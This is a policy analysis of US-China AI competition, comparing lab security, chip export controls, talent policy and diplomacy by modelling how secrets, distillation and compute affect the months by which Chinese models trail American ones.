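# Lab Security, Export Controls, Talent Policy and Diplomacy: How the Causes of Chinese AI Progress Should Set US Priorities

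## The four policies and the rival explanations of Chinese progress

Companies in the United States and China compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, and the American companies have so far stayed ahead. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the field, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. The capability gap, the time by which Chinese models trail American ones, has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14.

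American officials and companies have four main ways to keep the gap open or make it less dangerous. They can secure AI companies against theft and copying, restrict chip sales, attract researchers and negotiate with Beijing. Money, skilled officials and the patience of AI companies are all limited, and the policies can conflict. Strict vetting, for example, may drive away foreign researchers admitted under a generous visa rule. Which policies the United States should prioritize depends in large part on why Chinese models improve. If a team in Hangzhou developed a method itself, better security at American labs would not have prevented it. Giving a member of that team a visa would still leave the team able to rent American chips in Malaysia.

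### What goes into a frontier model

Developers build a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, from compute, algorithms, data and the work of skilled people. Compute is processing power, and it comes from thousands of specialised chips in data centres. Algorithms are the methods, from the design of the model to the sequence of training steps. Data include trillions of words from the internet, examples that people write and text that other models generate. Researchers and engineers decide what to try, and they need compute to find out whether it works. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments.

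The gains from better chips and better methods multiply. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a think-tank study from early 2025, cites Epoch AI's estimates that computing resources were growing 4.6-fold a year and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. Effective compute, the product of the two, was therefore growing 13.8-fold a year (4.6 × 3).

Training an AI model produces a file of numbers called the model weights. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, says the file for a leading model is several terabytes, which makes it awkward to steal but not impossible. Anyone who has the file can run and modify the model without the research team, the months of work or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into it. An open-weight model is one whose developer lets anyone download the file. Most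 of the best American models are closed, and customers pay for access. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a House committee that many Chinese companies release their weights along with detailed technical reports.

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods and know-how that improve AI systems or make them cheaper to train. Toner notes that one may fit into a sentence or two, and researchers often carry them in their heads from one employer to the next. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues judge such insights harder to protect than model weights because they leak through conversations and visible screens.

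In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a stronger model (the teacher), keeps the useful answers and trains a weaker model (the student) on them. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published in The Standard, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with a second OpenAI model. They assembled 10,750 bilingual examples and used them to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Companies also distil their own large models to make cheap small ones, and the White House has called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of building open models, as LawAI, a legal research institute, notes. American companies object when a competitor distils their models without permission, which breaches their terms of service. The competitor doesn't obtain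 the teacher's weights this way and still has to train the student.

### Five sources of Chinese progress

Some Chinese progress may come from stolen secrets. Toner lists two cases. In 2023, an intruder took details of OpenAI's methods from its internal messages. In January 2026, a US court convicted Linwei Ding, a Google employee, of taking confidential files, many of them about Google's AI chips. Neither case shows that a Chinese model improved as a result.

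A company can distill a model through customer accounts, without breaking into the developer's systems. Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, has accused three Chinese companies of using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

Public diffusion is the spread of methods through papers, open code and openly released models. American companies used to publish most of what they found and now publish much less. Chinese companies have partly taken over this role, and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes an industry organised around open development. A Chinese company can therefore learn a good deal from other Chinese companies. Chan gives the example of Z.ai, which adopted a design that DeepSeek had developed to reduce the computation and memory a model needs.

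That design is an example of independent invention, which covers anything a developer's own research yields. This includes a rival's unpublished method if the developer arrives at it without access to the rival's work. China has the researchers to do this. Chan reports that up to half of the researchers represented at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022 were Chinese.

The remaining source is American chips. Chinese companies buy some legally, smuggle others and rent others in data centres abroad (remote access). The 80,000 Hours podcast episode *China's AI runs on American chips* describes remote access as the largest of these channels and projects that American chips will supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027.

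### Why "secrets or innovation" is too coarse

The sources of Chinese AI progress multiply each other's effects, which is one reason the usual public question, whether China steals or innovates, is too coarse. Suppose a Chinese company has a tenth as much compute as an American rival and uses methods a third as efficient, so its effective compute is a thirtieth of the rival's. Copying the rival's methods would lift it to a tenth, and so would tripling its chips. Doing both would lift it to three-tenths, and it would then make no sense to ask which of the two produced the resulting model.

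Attempts to divide up the credit run into this problem. 80,000 Hours reports that researchers estimate China's shortage of compute alone should put its models about 13 months behind, yet the actual gap is about six and a half. It also cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that distillation closes roughly half the gap, an effect equal to having four times as many chips. Distillation would then explain the entire difference, leaving no role for leaks, published methods or DeepSeek's own inventions, which seems unlikely. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can be worth several times more compute but doubts that this covers a tenfold shortage. Toner thinks distillation's contribution cannot be determined from public information, and she doubts that it is the main factor.

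There is also a large grey area between theft and invention. Epoch AI says a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with little public information. Several companies also followed OpenAI within months of its launch of o1, the first of the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Launching a product shows competitors that something can be done, which is a strong hint about where to look, and lab security can't prevent that.

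A policy's value depends on how much it can reduce a source of Chinese progress and how easily Chinese developers can replace what they lose. The biggest source is therefore not always the best target. If Chinese researchers could steal a method today but would need only four months to find it themselves, perfect security for that method would delay them by four months.

### What each policy does

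Lab security is mainly the companies' own job. They guard weights, limit who knows which secrets, vet staff and look for customers who are distilling their models, so this policy addresses stolen secrets and distillation. Government can help, and Security Management, a trade magazine, reports a White House plan to share information with companies about foreign distillation campaigns. Strong protection gets expensive, though. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that companies could need isolated facilities, intensive vetting and restrictions on travel and remote work to defend against the most capable states. According to another RAND study, overly strict requirements could hold back innovation and keep small firms out. Toner also expects tighter checks on customers to flag plenty of legitimate use.

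The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls, deciding which sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines need a licence and pursuing violators. In early 2025 it had fewer than 600 employees to cover every kind of controlled export, according to CSIS. Its rules directly affect the supply of American chips, but for years they left a large gap because BIS had advised that they did not cover sales of computing capacity, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 now covers data centres that provide significant compute to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Commerce Department does not set this policy alone, since BIS (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council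 with writing that rule. Chan also sees a drawback in the controls, because they have pushed Beijing to speed up its own chip industry.

Talent policy works through visas, work permits and permanent residence, which the Department of Homeland Security and the State Department administer, and through what companies pay. Epoch AI puts early-career research salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic at about twice DeepSeek's after adjusting for the cost of living. The policy mostly affects independent invention, because researchers who move to California will have their next ideas there. But it reaches only people who are willing to move, and CSIS notes that DeepSeek's technical team appears to have studied and trained almost entirely in China. It also complicates lab security, because every recruit is another person who could later leave with secrets.

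The White House leads diplomacy with Beijing, and other departments take part. Of the four policies, diplomacy does the least to slow Chinese progress. Its main use is to make the competition less dangerous, for instance through the common safety protocols and warning channels that Chan proposes. Officials can also raise distillation in talks, as Commerce Department officials did in Chengdu in July 2026. The Standard reports that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against outright theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments.

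Set against the five sources, the policies cover the ground unevenly.

| Source | Lab security | Export controls | Talent policy | Diplomacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen secrets | Direct: fewer thefts and leaks | Indirect: a stolen method still needs chips | Mixed: good jobs keep know-how in the US, but more recruits mean more people to vet | Weak: promises are hard to check |
| Distillation | Direct but partial: account checks and monitoring | Indirect: the student model needs chips; trade blacklists can punish distillers | Little | Possible, with no commitments so far |
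| Public diffusion | None, unless companies publish less | Indirect: published methods need chips | Little | None |
| Independent invention | None | Indirect: fewer chips, fewer experiments | Direct: some inventors move to the US | None |
| American chips | Little | Direct: limits on sale, smuggling and rental | None | Possible: chip rules can become a bargaining item |

Export controls apply to every row, because every other source of progress still requires chips to produce a model. That breadth is the best general argument for them, but it holds only to the extent that the controls are enforced, and only until China can make enough good chips of its own. On the blacklists in the distillation row, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in July 2026 that sanctions and the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that face special export restrictions, would be "on the table" for covert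 distillation on an industrial scale, according to a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times. None of the four policies directly addresses public diffusion, because Washington cannot control what Chinese companies publish for one another.

### How the argument arose

The US government imposed its first broad chip controls on 7 October 2022. They covered chips that exceeded thresholds for both processing power and the speed of the links between chips. Officials expected Chinese buyers to fall back on the V100, which Nvidia had introduced in 2017. Nvidia instead took its much better A100, slowed the links by blowing fuses on the finished chip, and sold it in China as the A800. It later sold a similar variant of the newer H100, the H800. Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not close the gap until October 2023. Chinese companies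 bought enormous numbers of both chips before then.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, then argued in his book-length 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* (dated 4 June by Lawfare) that Washington was protecting the wrong thing. In the chapter *Lock Down the Labs*, he estimated that algorithmic efficiency was growing by about half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, each year. A few years of secrets could therefore be worth a 10- to 100-fold increase in compute, while chip controls raised Chinese companies' computing costs perhaps threefold. There was also far more to steal than before, he wrote, because American companies had stopped publishing and were developing the methods that would succeed simple scaling. He called protecting such breakthroughs "a much bigger deal than export controls on compute". The comparison depends on his expectation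 that American companies would be years ahead if they kept their secrets, which assumes that Chinese researchers would not soon find the same methods themselves.

Seven months later that expectation looked doubtful. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a subsidiary of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, released R1, a reasoning model broadly comparable to American models of the previous year. DeepSeek had reported using 2.788 million hours of H800 time for V3, the model it released the month before. At $2 an hour that is about $5.6 million, which covers the final training run but not the experiments behind it. Nvidia lost about $600 billion of market value in a day. Many people read R1 as proof of independent invention, and some, including the law professor Angela Zhang, argued that chip restrictions had inadvertently spurred it. CSIS replies that companies in both countries were already pursuing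 efficiency for their own reasons.

DeepSeek made real innovations. American researchers reproduced some of its results, and CSIS counts several of its methods as new, though US companies had already discovered others without disclosing them. But DeepSeek also drew on the other sources. High-Flyer owned more than 10,000 American A100 chips by mid-2022 and could legally buy H800s for a year. The open literature included the mixture-of-experts design, which lets a model run only part of itself for each word. OpenAI said it was reviewing signs of distillation, and early DeepSeek models often introduced themselves as ChatGPT. CSIS finds the evidence of distillation quite strong, although a model could also learn to call itself ChatGPT from text on the open web. The evidence of leaks is suggestive at most. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, visited San Francisco in mid-2024 and met researchers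 there, some of them from OpenAI.

R1 did not refute Aschenbrenner either, because he had also predicted a strong Chinese follower if secrets kept leaking. Liang himself said in July 2024 that money had never been his company's difficulty and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem."

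## A model for comparing secrecy with chips

Liang thought a shortage of chips held China back. Aschenbrenner thought secrecy at American companies would hold it back further. Comparing the chip shortage with secrecy requires a common unit, such as the number of months each adds to the US lead.

### Effective compute and months of lead

Let C be the compute that a country's best developers can use and A the efficiency of their methods. Their effective compute is then

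E = C × A

Suppose effective compute grows by a factor g each year in both countries, and the United States has r times as much as China. China reaches today's American level after t years, where g^t = r. Solving for t and converting to months gives

lead = 12 × ln(r) / ln(g)

If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, g is 15, and a tenfold advantage in effective compute is a lead of 10.2 months. With faster growth, the same ratio gives a shorter lead, because the follower reaches the leader's current level sooner. At these rates, the average seven-month gap between American and Chinese models corresponds to a roughly fivefold advantage in effective compute.

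### How long a secret protects a lead

An unpublished method gives American developers an edge until Chinese developers learn it. They can learn it through a leak (which includes theft), read it in a publication or invent it themselves, so the edge lasts until the earliest of the three dates:

T = min(T_leak, T_publication, T_invention)

Security changes only the date of the leak. Suppose a method would leak after two months and Chinese researchers would find it themselves after four. Security that prevents the leak until month four delays their access by two months, and preventing it for longer, even ten years, adds no further delay.

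*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) applies the same rule to finished models. A rival obtains a substitute for a withheld model by the fastest of several routes, including theft, distillation and its own development. Each route has a constant rate of success per year, and the rates add up, so blocking even a slower route adds some delay. If a leak would take a year on average and invention four months, their rates are one and three a year, and the average wait is three months. Perfect security removes the leak and lengthens the wait to four months. If invention would instead take two years on average, perfect security would lengthen the wait from eight months to 24.

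So much depends on how soon China would reinvent a given secret, and the evidence is thin. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI showed its first reasoning models, and Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the idea in about two weeks. But OpenAI's launch had given both companies a hint, and a secret that never appears in a product would not provide one. CSIS found, however, that DeepSeek had also worked out some methods that American companies never disclosed. Toner told senators that Chinese AI scientists are "genuinely innovative" and that policy should not assume their advances rest solely on theft.

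Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* has a good counterexample in quantitative trading firms. People in the business told him they could give away a firm's edge in an hour's conversation, yet he writes that these firms manage to keep their secrets. Some valuable methods evidently stay hidden from clever, well-paid competitors.

### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative. Nobody has shown that Washington could halve China's chips or that better security would buy six months.

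If tighter controls halve the compute available to Chinese developers, r doubles, whatever its starting value. If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, that doubling extends the lead by 12 × ln(2)/ln(15), or 3.1 months.

If security delays every secret by six months and China's access to chips is unaffected, Chinese methods will be less effective by a factor of √3, or 1.73, than they would have been. The lead grows by 12 × ln(1.73)/ln(15), or 2.4 months. This is less than six months because China's compute keeps increasing during the delay.

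If efficiency grows sixfold a year instead, delaying the secrets adds more (3.2 months) than halving the chips (2.4 months). The two gains are equal when efficiency grows fourfold a year, because half a year of progress then has the same effect as doubling the chips. The growth rate of compute changes the size of both gains but not which is larger.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Months of lead from halving China's chips | From delaying secrets by six months | From delaying secrets by two months |
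|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 3x | 3.1 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 6x | 2.4 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| 10x | 2.1 | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| 50x | 1.5 | 4.3 | 1.4 |

The last column shows the case where China would reinvent each method so soon that security gains only two months. Secrecy then adds 0.8 months at threefold growth and 1.1 months at sixfold. Two months of secrecy would match the effect of halving chips only at 64-fold growth.

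But halving a country's chips through export controls would be difficult. If better enforcement removed a fifth of Chinese compute, the lead would grow by 1.0 month at threefold growth and 0.8 months at sixfold, about as much as two months of secrecy would add. The ranking depends at least as much on how far each policy can realistically change its own variable as on the growth rates.

### How fast compute and methods improve

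The fivefold figure for compute is fairly well supported. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), in its 5 November update, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. Within that interval, halving China's chips adds 2.9 to 3.3 months if efficiency grows threefold.

Training runs can't outgrow the supply of chips forever, and the same dashboard shows the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter growing only 2.5-fold a year. If training compute slowed to that rate, halving China's chips would add 4.1 months and a six-month delay to secrets would add 3.3 months, both more than under the current trend.

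Estimates of algorithmic progress are much less certain. The threefold figure comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which compared 231 models and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of five to 14 months. A later calculation with newer data gave a wider range, from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. The sixfold figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which put models and benchmarks on a single scale so that models tested on different benchmarks could be compared. Its estimates ranged from twofold to 50-fold across model families, and two other methods in the same paper gave tenfold and 20-fold.

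Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review from February 2026, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of two- to 50-fold. Unlike most earlier estimates, this one is meant to include gains from post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant or a reasoning model. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a running list of its work, had no newer estimate of the rate in late November.

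Other estimates are both higher and lower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two- to sixfold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of about fourfold, which is the break-even rate in the example. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites 3.22-fold (90% interval 1.54 to 6.75), derived from the falling price of running open-weight models at a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a science test. The highest estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and depends on subjective weights for trends at different capability levels.

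At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold growth, six months of secrecy is worth 3.5 months, and halving chips is worth 2.1. But Epoch's interval easily includes rates at which halving chips comes out ahead, so we can't tell from the growth rates alone which policy is worth more.

These estimates may also overstate what companies can keep secret. Epoch AI suspects that most of the measured gain comes from better data rather than cleverer algorithms. A brief description isn't enough to reproduce a dataset, so a rival has to copy the files, pay for similar data or distil an American model. Keeping methods secret doesn't prevent distillation.

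Some gains also depend on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold improvement in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations one at a time from small models and could explain less than a tenfold gain. Innovations they took from other papers explained less than another tenfold. Much of the remainder came from methods that help more as models get larger. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as its predecessor in one small training run and 26 times as efficient in a run with 30 times the compute. The transformer was public knowledge almost from the start, so measured progress includes gains that were never secret, as well as gains that require many chips.

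Suppose secret and published methods contribute equally to each year's threefold gain, each supplying a factor of 1.73. Delaying the secrets by six months then adds 1.2 months of lead instead of 2.4.

### What Aschenbrenner's claim needs

In the model, keeping secrets for d years gives an advantage equal to the yearly growth factor in efficiency raised to the power d. At Aschenbrenner's rate of half an order of magnitude (3.2-fold) a year, it takes two years of secrecy to gain the tenfold advantage he expected from secrets, and four years to gain the 100-fold one. Secrets have to be kept for 11 or 12 months to outweigh the threefold handicap he attributed to chip controls, or just under six months if efficiency grows tenfold a year.

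The claim therefore holds only if secrets stay out of Chinese hands for between half a year and several years, with no earlier publication or independent invention. Most of the measured progress must also consist of methods that companies can hide, and chip controls must put China at only a threefold disadvantage. That last figure may be low, because controls can limit the quantity of chips as well as raise their price, and a company that can't get more chips at any price may fall much further behind. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined, but Anthropic also had far more money, so export controls explain only some of the difference.

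He also made an argument that doesn't rely on average rates. In 2024 he wrote that developers were running out of text to train on, and that beyond this "data wall" extra compute would stop improving models until someone found a new approach. A country without that approach would be stuck however many chips it had, and E = C × A would be the wrong formula. Reasoning models, which learn partly by trial and error, are plausibly the approach he had in mind. However much R1 owed to invention, copying or leaks, OpenAI's head start was only four months, far less than the two years needed for a tenfold advantage at his rate. This is only one case, and he might reply that it shows how badly OpenAI guarded its work.

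*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) is the largest statistical test so far. It covers 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and relates each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, release period and developer. The release period captures progress that all developers share, and the developer's identity captures the company's own "secret sauce". Compute explained 77% of the best model's performance in the first period and 88% in the last. Over the whole span, shared progress multiplied effective compute by 7.5, while the top model's training compute rose almost 5,000-fold.

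This evidence counts against a large secret advantage at the frontier, but less decisively than the percentages suggest. In the regression, as in E = C × A, a threefold edge in methods has the same effect as a threefold edge in chips. Compute dominates because it varied much more than methods did over those years. Two rivals at a single moment may differ by much less than 5,000-fold in compute, and then differences in method matter. Mertens and colleagues find such differences among smaller models, where some developers are up to 61 times as efficient as others. Their "secret sauce" also includes good datasets and teacher models, so that figure partly reflects distillation. The data also stop in March 2025, when reasoning models were new and the divergence between companies that Aschenbrenner predicted had had less than a year to appear.

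Their results do support the narrower conclusion that a country is unlikely to stay at the frontier for long without plenty of compute. This is a reason to take chip controls seriously even if secrets are valuable.

### Experiments, breakthroughs and finished models

The model treats chips and methods as independent, but researchers need chips to find out which methods work. Many ideas look good on a small AI model but fail on a large one, as a member of the team behind OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has explained. Having fewer chips should therefore slow the invention of new methods as well as reduce the size of training runs.

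The two policies are therefore complements, since strong export controls can make lab security more worthwhile. In the earlier example, a method would leak after two months, and Chinese researchers would invent it after four. If a shortage of chips for experiments pushes the invention back to month six, good security would delay Chinese access by four months instead of two, and its contribution to the lead (at threefold growth) would double from 0.8 to 1.6 months.

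Theft also becomes more tempting, because a thief who learns which ideas survived testing does not need the compute that the victim used to test the ideas that failed. This helps developers with few chips the most.

Averages also obscure how much a single breakthrough can be worth. Early reasoning models brought a gain worth roughly ten times the compute on some mathematics and science benchmarks, according to an estimate that Epoch AI lists. At the rates in the example, a secret worth that much adds 10.2 months to the lead for as long as it is kept, as much as taking away 90% of China's chips would. The gain disappears once Chinese developers have the method and train a model with it. Even so, a few such secrets could be worth more than hundreds of small improvements, and protecting a few is cheaper. Aschenbrenner estimated that only dozens of people at a company need to know the key details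 of a breakthrough, at a time when thousands across the leading companies had access to the most important secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise make compartmentalisation, which limits how many people know a whole method, the central principle of their security framework, and they leave each company to judge which methods deserve it.

A model's capability may also not match the effective compute used to train it. Among models from the same developer, after adjusting for release period, Mertens and colleagues find that those at the 90th percentile use compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. That factor is much larger than any in the worked example, so a single well-made or botched model could move the apparent lead by more than either policy does. Distillation is also hard to represent in this framework. As Epoch AI points out, it lets a student model reach an existing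 capability with less compute, but not surpass the best teacher. It works like a rise in A that stops at the American frontier.

A lead of a few months also means only that China reaches the same capabilities later. Hampton (2025), in *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?*, distinguishes between keeping China behind the United States and keeping it from ever reaching a particular dangerous capability. Neither policy can prevent China from reaching a given capability for long if efficiency keeps improving, because the compute needed for it keeps falling. The case for delaying China by a few months therefore depends on what the United States would do with that time.

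### Can developers with little compute keep up?

Epoch AI's April 2026 analysis, *Keeping up with the GPTs*, examines whether a developer with a tenth of a rival's compute can make up the difference by innovating faster, replicating the rival's methods or distilling its models. Each approach narrows the gap only if it helps the developer with less compute more than it helps the rival, because equal gains would leave the gap at tenfold.

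Chip scarcity probably doesn't increase invention overall. It pushes developers towards efficiency, and they may take risks that a company with an enormous training run at stake would avoid. DeepSeek's methods for saving memory and training reasoning models are good examples. But richer companies can run more experiments and pay more for talent, and modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google.

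Replication helps somewhat more, although it takes time. A developer that understood a new method on launch day would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and in practice it also has to work out what the method is. RoseTTAFold, the academic near-copy of AlphaFold 2, scored about 80% on an accuracy measure where the original scored 90%. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could simply copy. Know-how also moves both ways, since American companies read Chinese papers and researchers both join and leave richer employers.

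Distillation is the strongest candidate for replacing compute. DeepSeek transferred much of R1's ability to smaller "student" models by training them on about four billion tokens (fragments of words) of its output. MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, if each of its alleged exchanges was about 10,000 tokens long. But smaller students lose more of the original model's ability. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, while a 32-billion-parameter student scored 62.1% and a 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 33.8%. Reasoning across many kinds of task also seems to require the student to do its own large-scale trial and error, which takes compute. American companies can also keep their best models from the public.

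Epoch AI concludes that compute-poor developers probably can't close a tenfold gap, but acknowledges that the evidence is limited and that another breakthrough like reasoning could prove it wrong. It expects the gap between American and Chinese models not to narrow much over the next two or three years. After that, the gap depends on Chinese chip production, smuggling, rented computing power and how much Beijing spends.

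*China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, from the advocacy group America First Policy Institute, offers a different explanation. Chinese models have trailed by a steady few months since early 2025, and the institute thinks a regular cycle of distillation explains this better than independent innovation does. Such a cycle would produce a steady lag. But the formula for the lead also predicts one without any copying, whenever the ratio of effective compute stays constant and both countries grow at the same rate. Epoch AI weakly guesses that the overall compute gap hasn't changed much. A steady lag is therefore not enough to determine whether Chinese progress comes from copying or invention.

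### Whom secrecy delays

Secrecy slows everyone who has no other way to get the same capability, which may include people Washington would like to help. Commey's paper weighs this drawback for the release of model weights. It compares controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with almost no safeguards.

In Commey's baseline, a sophisticated adversary such as a state agency takes about 1.05 years on average to get a substitute for a withheld model. Defenders, including the volunteers who maintain open-source software, take about 1.43 years because they can't steal or reinvent it as easily. After one year, the adversary has a 61% chance of having a substitute, compared with 50% for the defenders, so releasing the model then would add more to the defenders' expected capability than to the adversary's. If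 the adversary already has a substitute, withholding the model deprives only the defenders.

In the model, withholding is still useful against small-time criminals, who have hardly any substitutes and get nearly the full benefit of an open release. Commey compared the four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Safeguarded open weights came out best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These shares aren't probabilities, and they depend heavily on the assumed ranges. Controlled access comes out best in 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones.

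The baseline times are also assumptions. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including the time a sophisticated actor needs to get a substitute by any route. The value of American secrets depends on that time too.

Commey studies finished models, but the same reasoning applies to methods. If Chinese developers would reinvent an American method within months, keeping it secret mainly delays American universities, smaller companies and allies. Guarding model weights can still be worthwhile in that case, because a criminal group that could never train a frontier model might be able to run a stolen one.

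### When the policies compete

Ranking the four policies matters only where the United States has to give up some of one to get more of another. Much of the time it doesn't, because the policies need different resources. Lab security mostly needs engineers' time and researchers' patience, export controls need enforcement staff, talent policy needs changes to visa rules, and diplomacy needs the attention of the president and a few senior officials. An engineer who restricts access to research code at Anthropic wouldn't otherwise be tracing smuggled chips in Malaysia, and the Commerce Department's investigators don't decide visa applications.

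The less demanding parts of lab security take few resources from other priorities. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five levels of protection for algorithmic secrets. The first two are close to ordinary good industry practice. The third adds a programme against insider threats and separates parts of the company's network, which is still workable for a normal company. Only the fourth and fifth, designed to defend against the most capable attackers, require the sealed facilities and intensive vetting.

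At those levels security starts to conflict with research and hiring. Aschenbrenner thinks a 10% slowdown would be worth accepting, because making 90% of the progress and keeping it secret is better than making all of it and having it instantly stolen. In the model, whether he is right depends on how Chinese developers get their methods. If they mostly copy American ones, a slower leader also means a slower follower, and the slowdown reduces the lead only a little. If they mostly invent their own, extreme security helps less, and they keep their pace while American developers slow down. At threefold growth, a 10% slowdown in American algorithmic progress would then shorten the lead by about half a month every year, which would cancel the benefit of a two-month delay in 20 months and that of a six-month delay in five years.

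Strict vetting can also undo the benefit of a generous visa rule. The remaining conflict is between chip controls and diplomacy. Relaxing the controls is an obvious thing for Beijing to ask for in return for an AI safety agreement, and a president who wants the agreement may be inclined to grant it. Officials can avoid some of these conflicts by reserving the strictest vetting for the few people who know a breakthrough in full, or by keeping chips out of safety talks.

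## What model comparisons show about copying and invention

The calculations above used Epoch AI's average gap of seven months between American and Chinese models. Other comparisons from 2026 give gaps from five weeks to eight months. The gap is much less useful as a clue to where Chinese progress comes from, though many people also treat it as one.

### Estimates of the gap

Epoch AI calculated its average in January 2026 from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. The index assigns each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. The model's expected score on a benchmark is then

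score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how fast scores rise with capability. Epoch fits all these numbers together, so a model doesn't need a score on every benchmark.

Epoch AI measures the lag for each day since 2023 by taking the best Chinese model and finding the last date on which the leading American model was no better, counting scores within one point as equal. The longest lag, 14 months, comes from May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4. That lag reflects GPT-4's unusually long lead as much as the pace of Chinese progress. GPT-4 topped the index for roughly a year, and Epoch AI notes that no later model has led for even a third as long.

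A later comparison from Epoch AI, covering 1 January to 28 May 2026, found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four months on a lenient test and six months on a stricter one. On the lenient test, an open model has caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of recalculations with resampled benchmark scores. On the stricter test, the open model's central score has to be higher. The leading open models in those months were Chinese, so these figures show roughly how far Chinese models trailed closed ones.

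The British and American governments have tested how far Chinese models lag. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from some a data analyst could do to others requiring ten years' experience in cybersecurity. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched American models that were four and five months older. In a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks in five fields and put it about eight months behind the American frontier, according to the copy of its findings in *Caisi states open models lag behind the American frontier*.

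The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, afterwards put the gap at three to five months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated a preliminary ECI of 155.5 for K3, between OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex from February and GPT-5.4 Pro from March. On the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that rates models, K3 came between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, released 49 and 37 days earlier.

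| Source | Comparison | Date | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best US model on the ECI | 2023 to January 2026 | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Best open and best closed model on the ECI | January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4, nine benchmarks | May 2026 | About 8 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 |
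| Nathan Lambert | Chinese and US models after Kimi K3 | 2026 | 3 to 5 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 on the ECI | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 |

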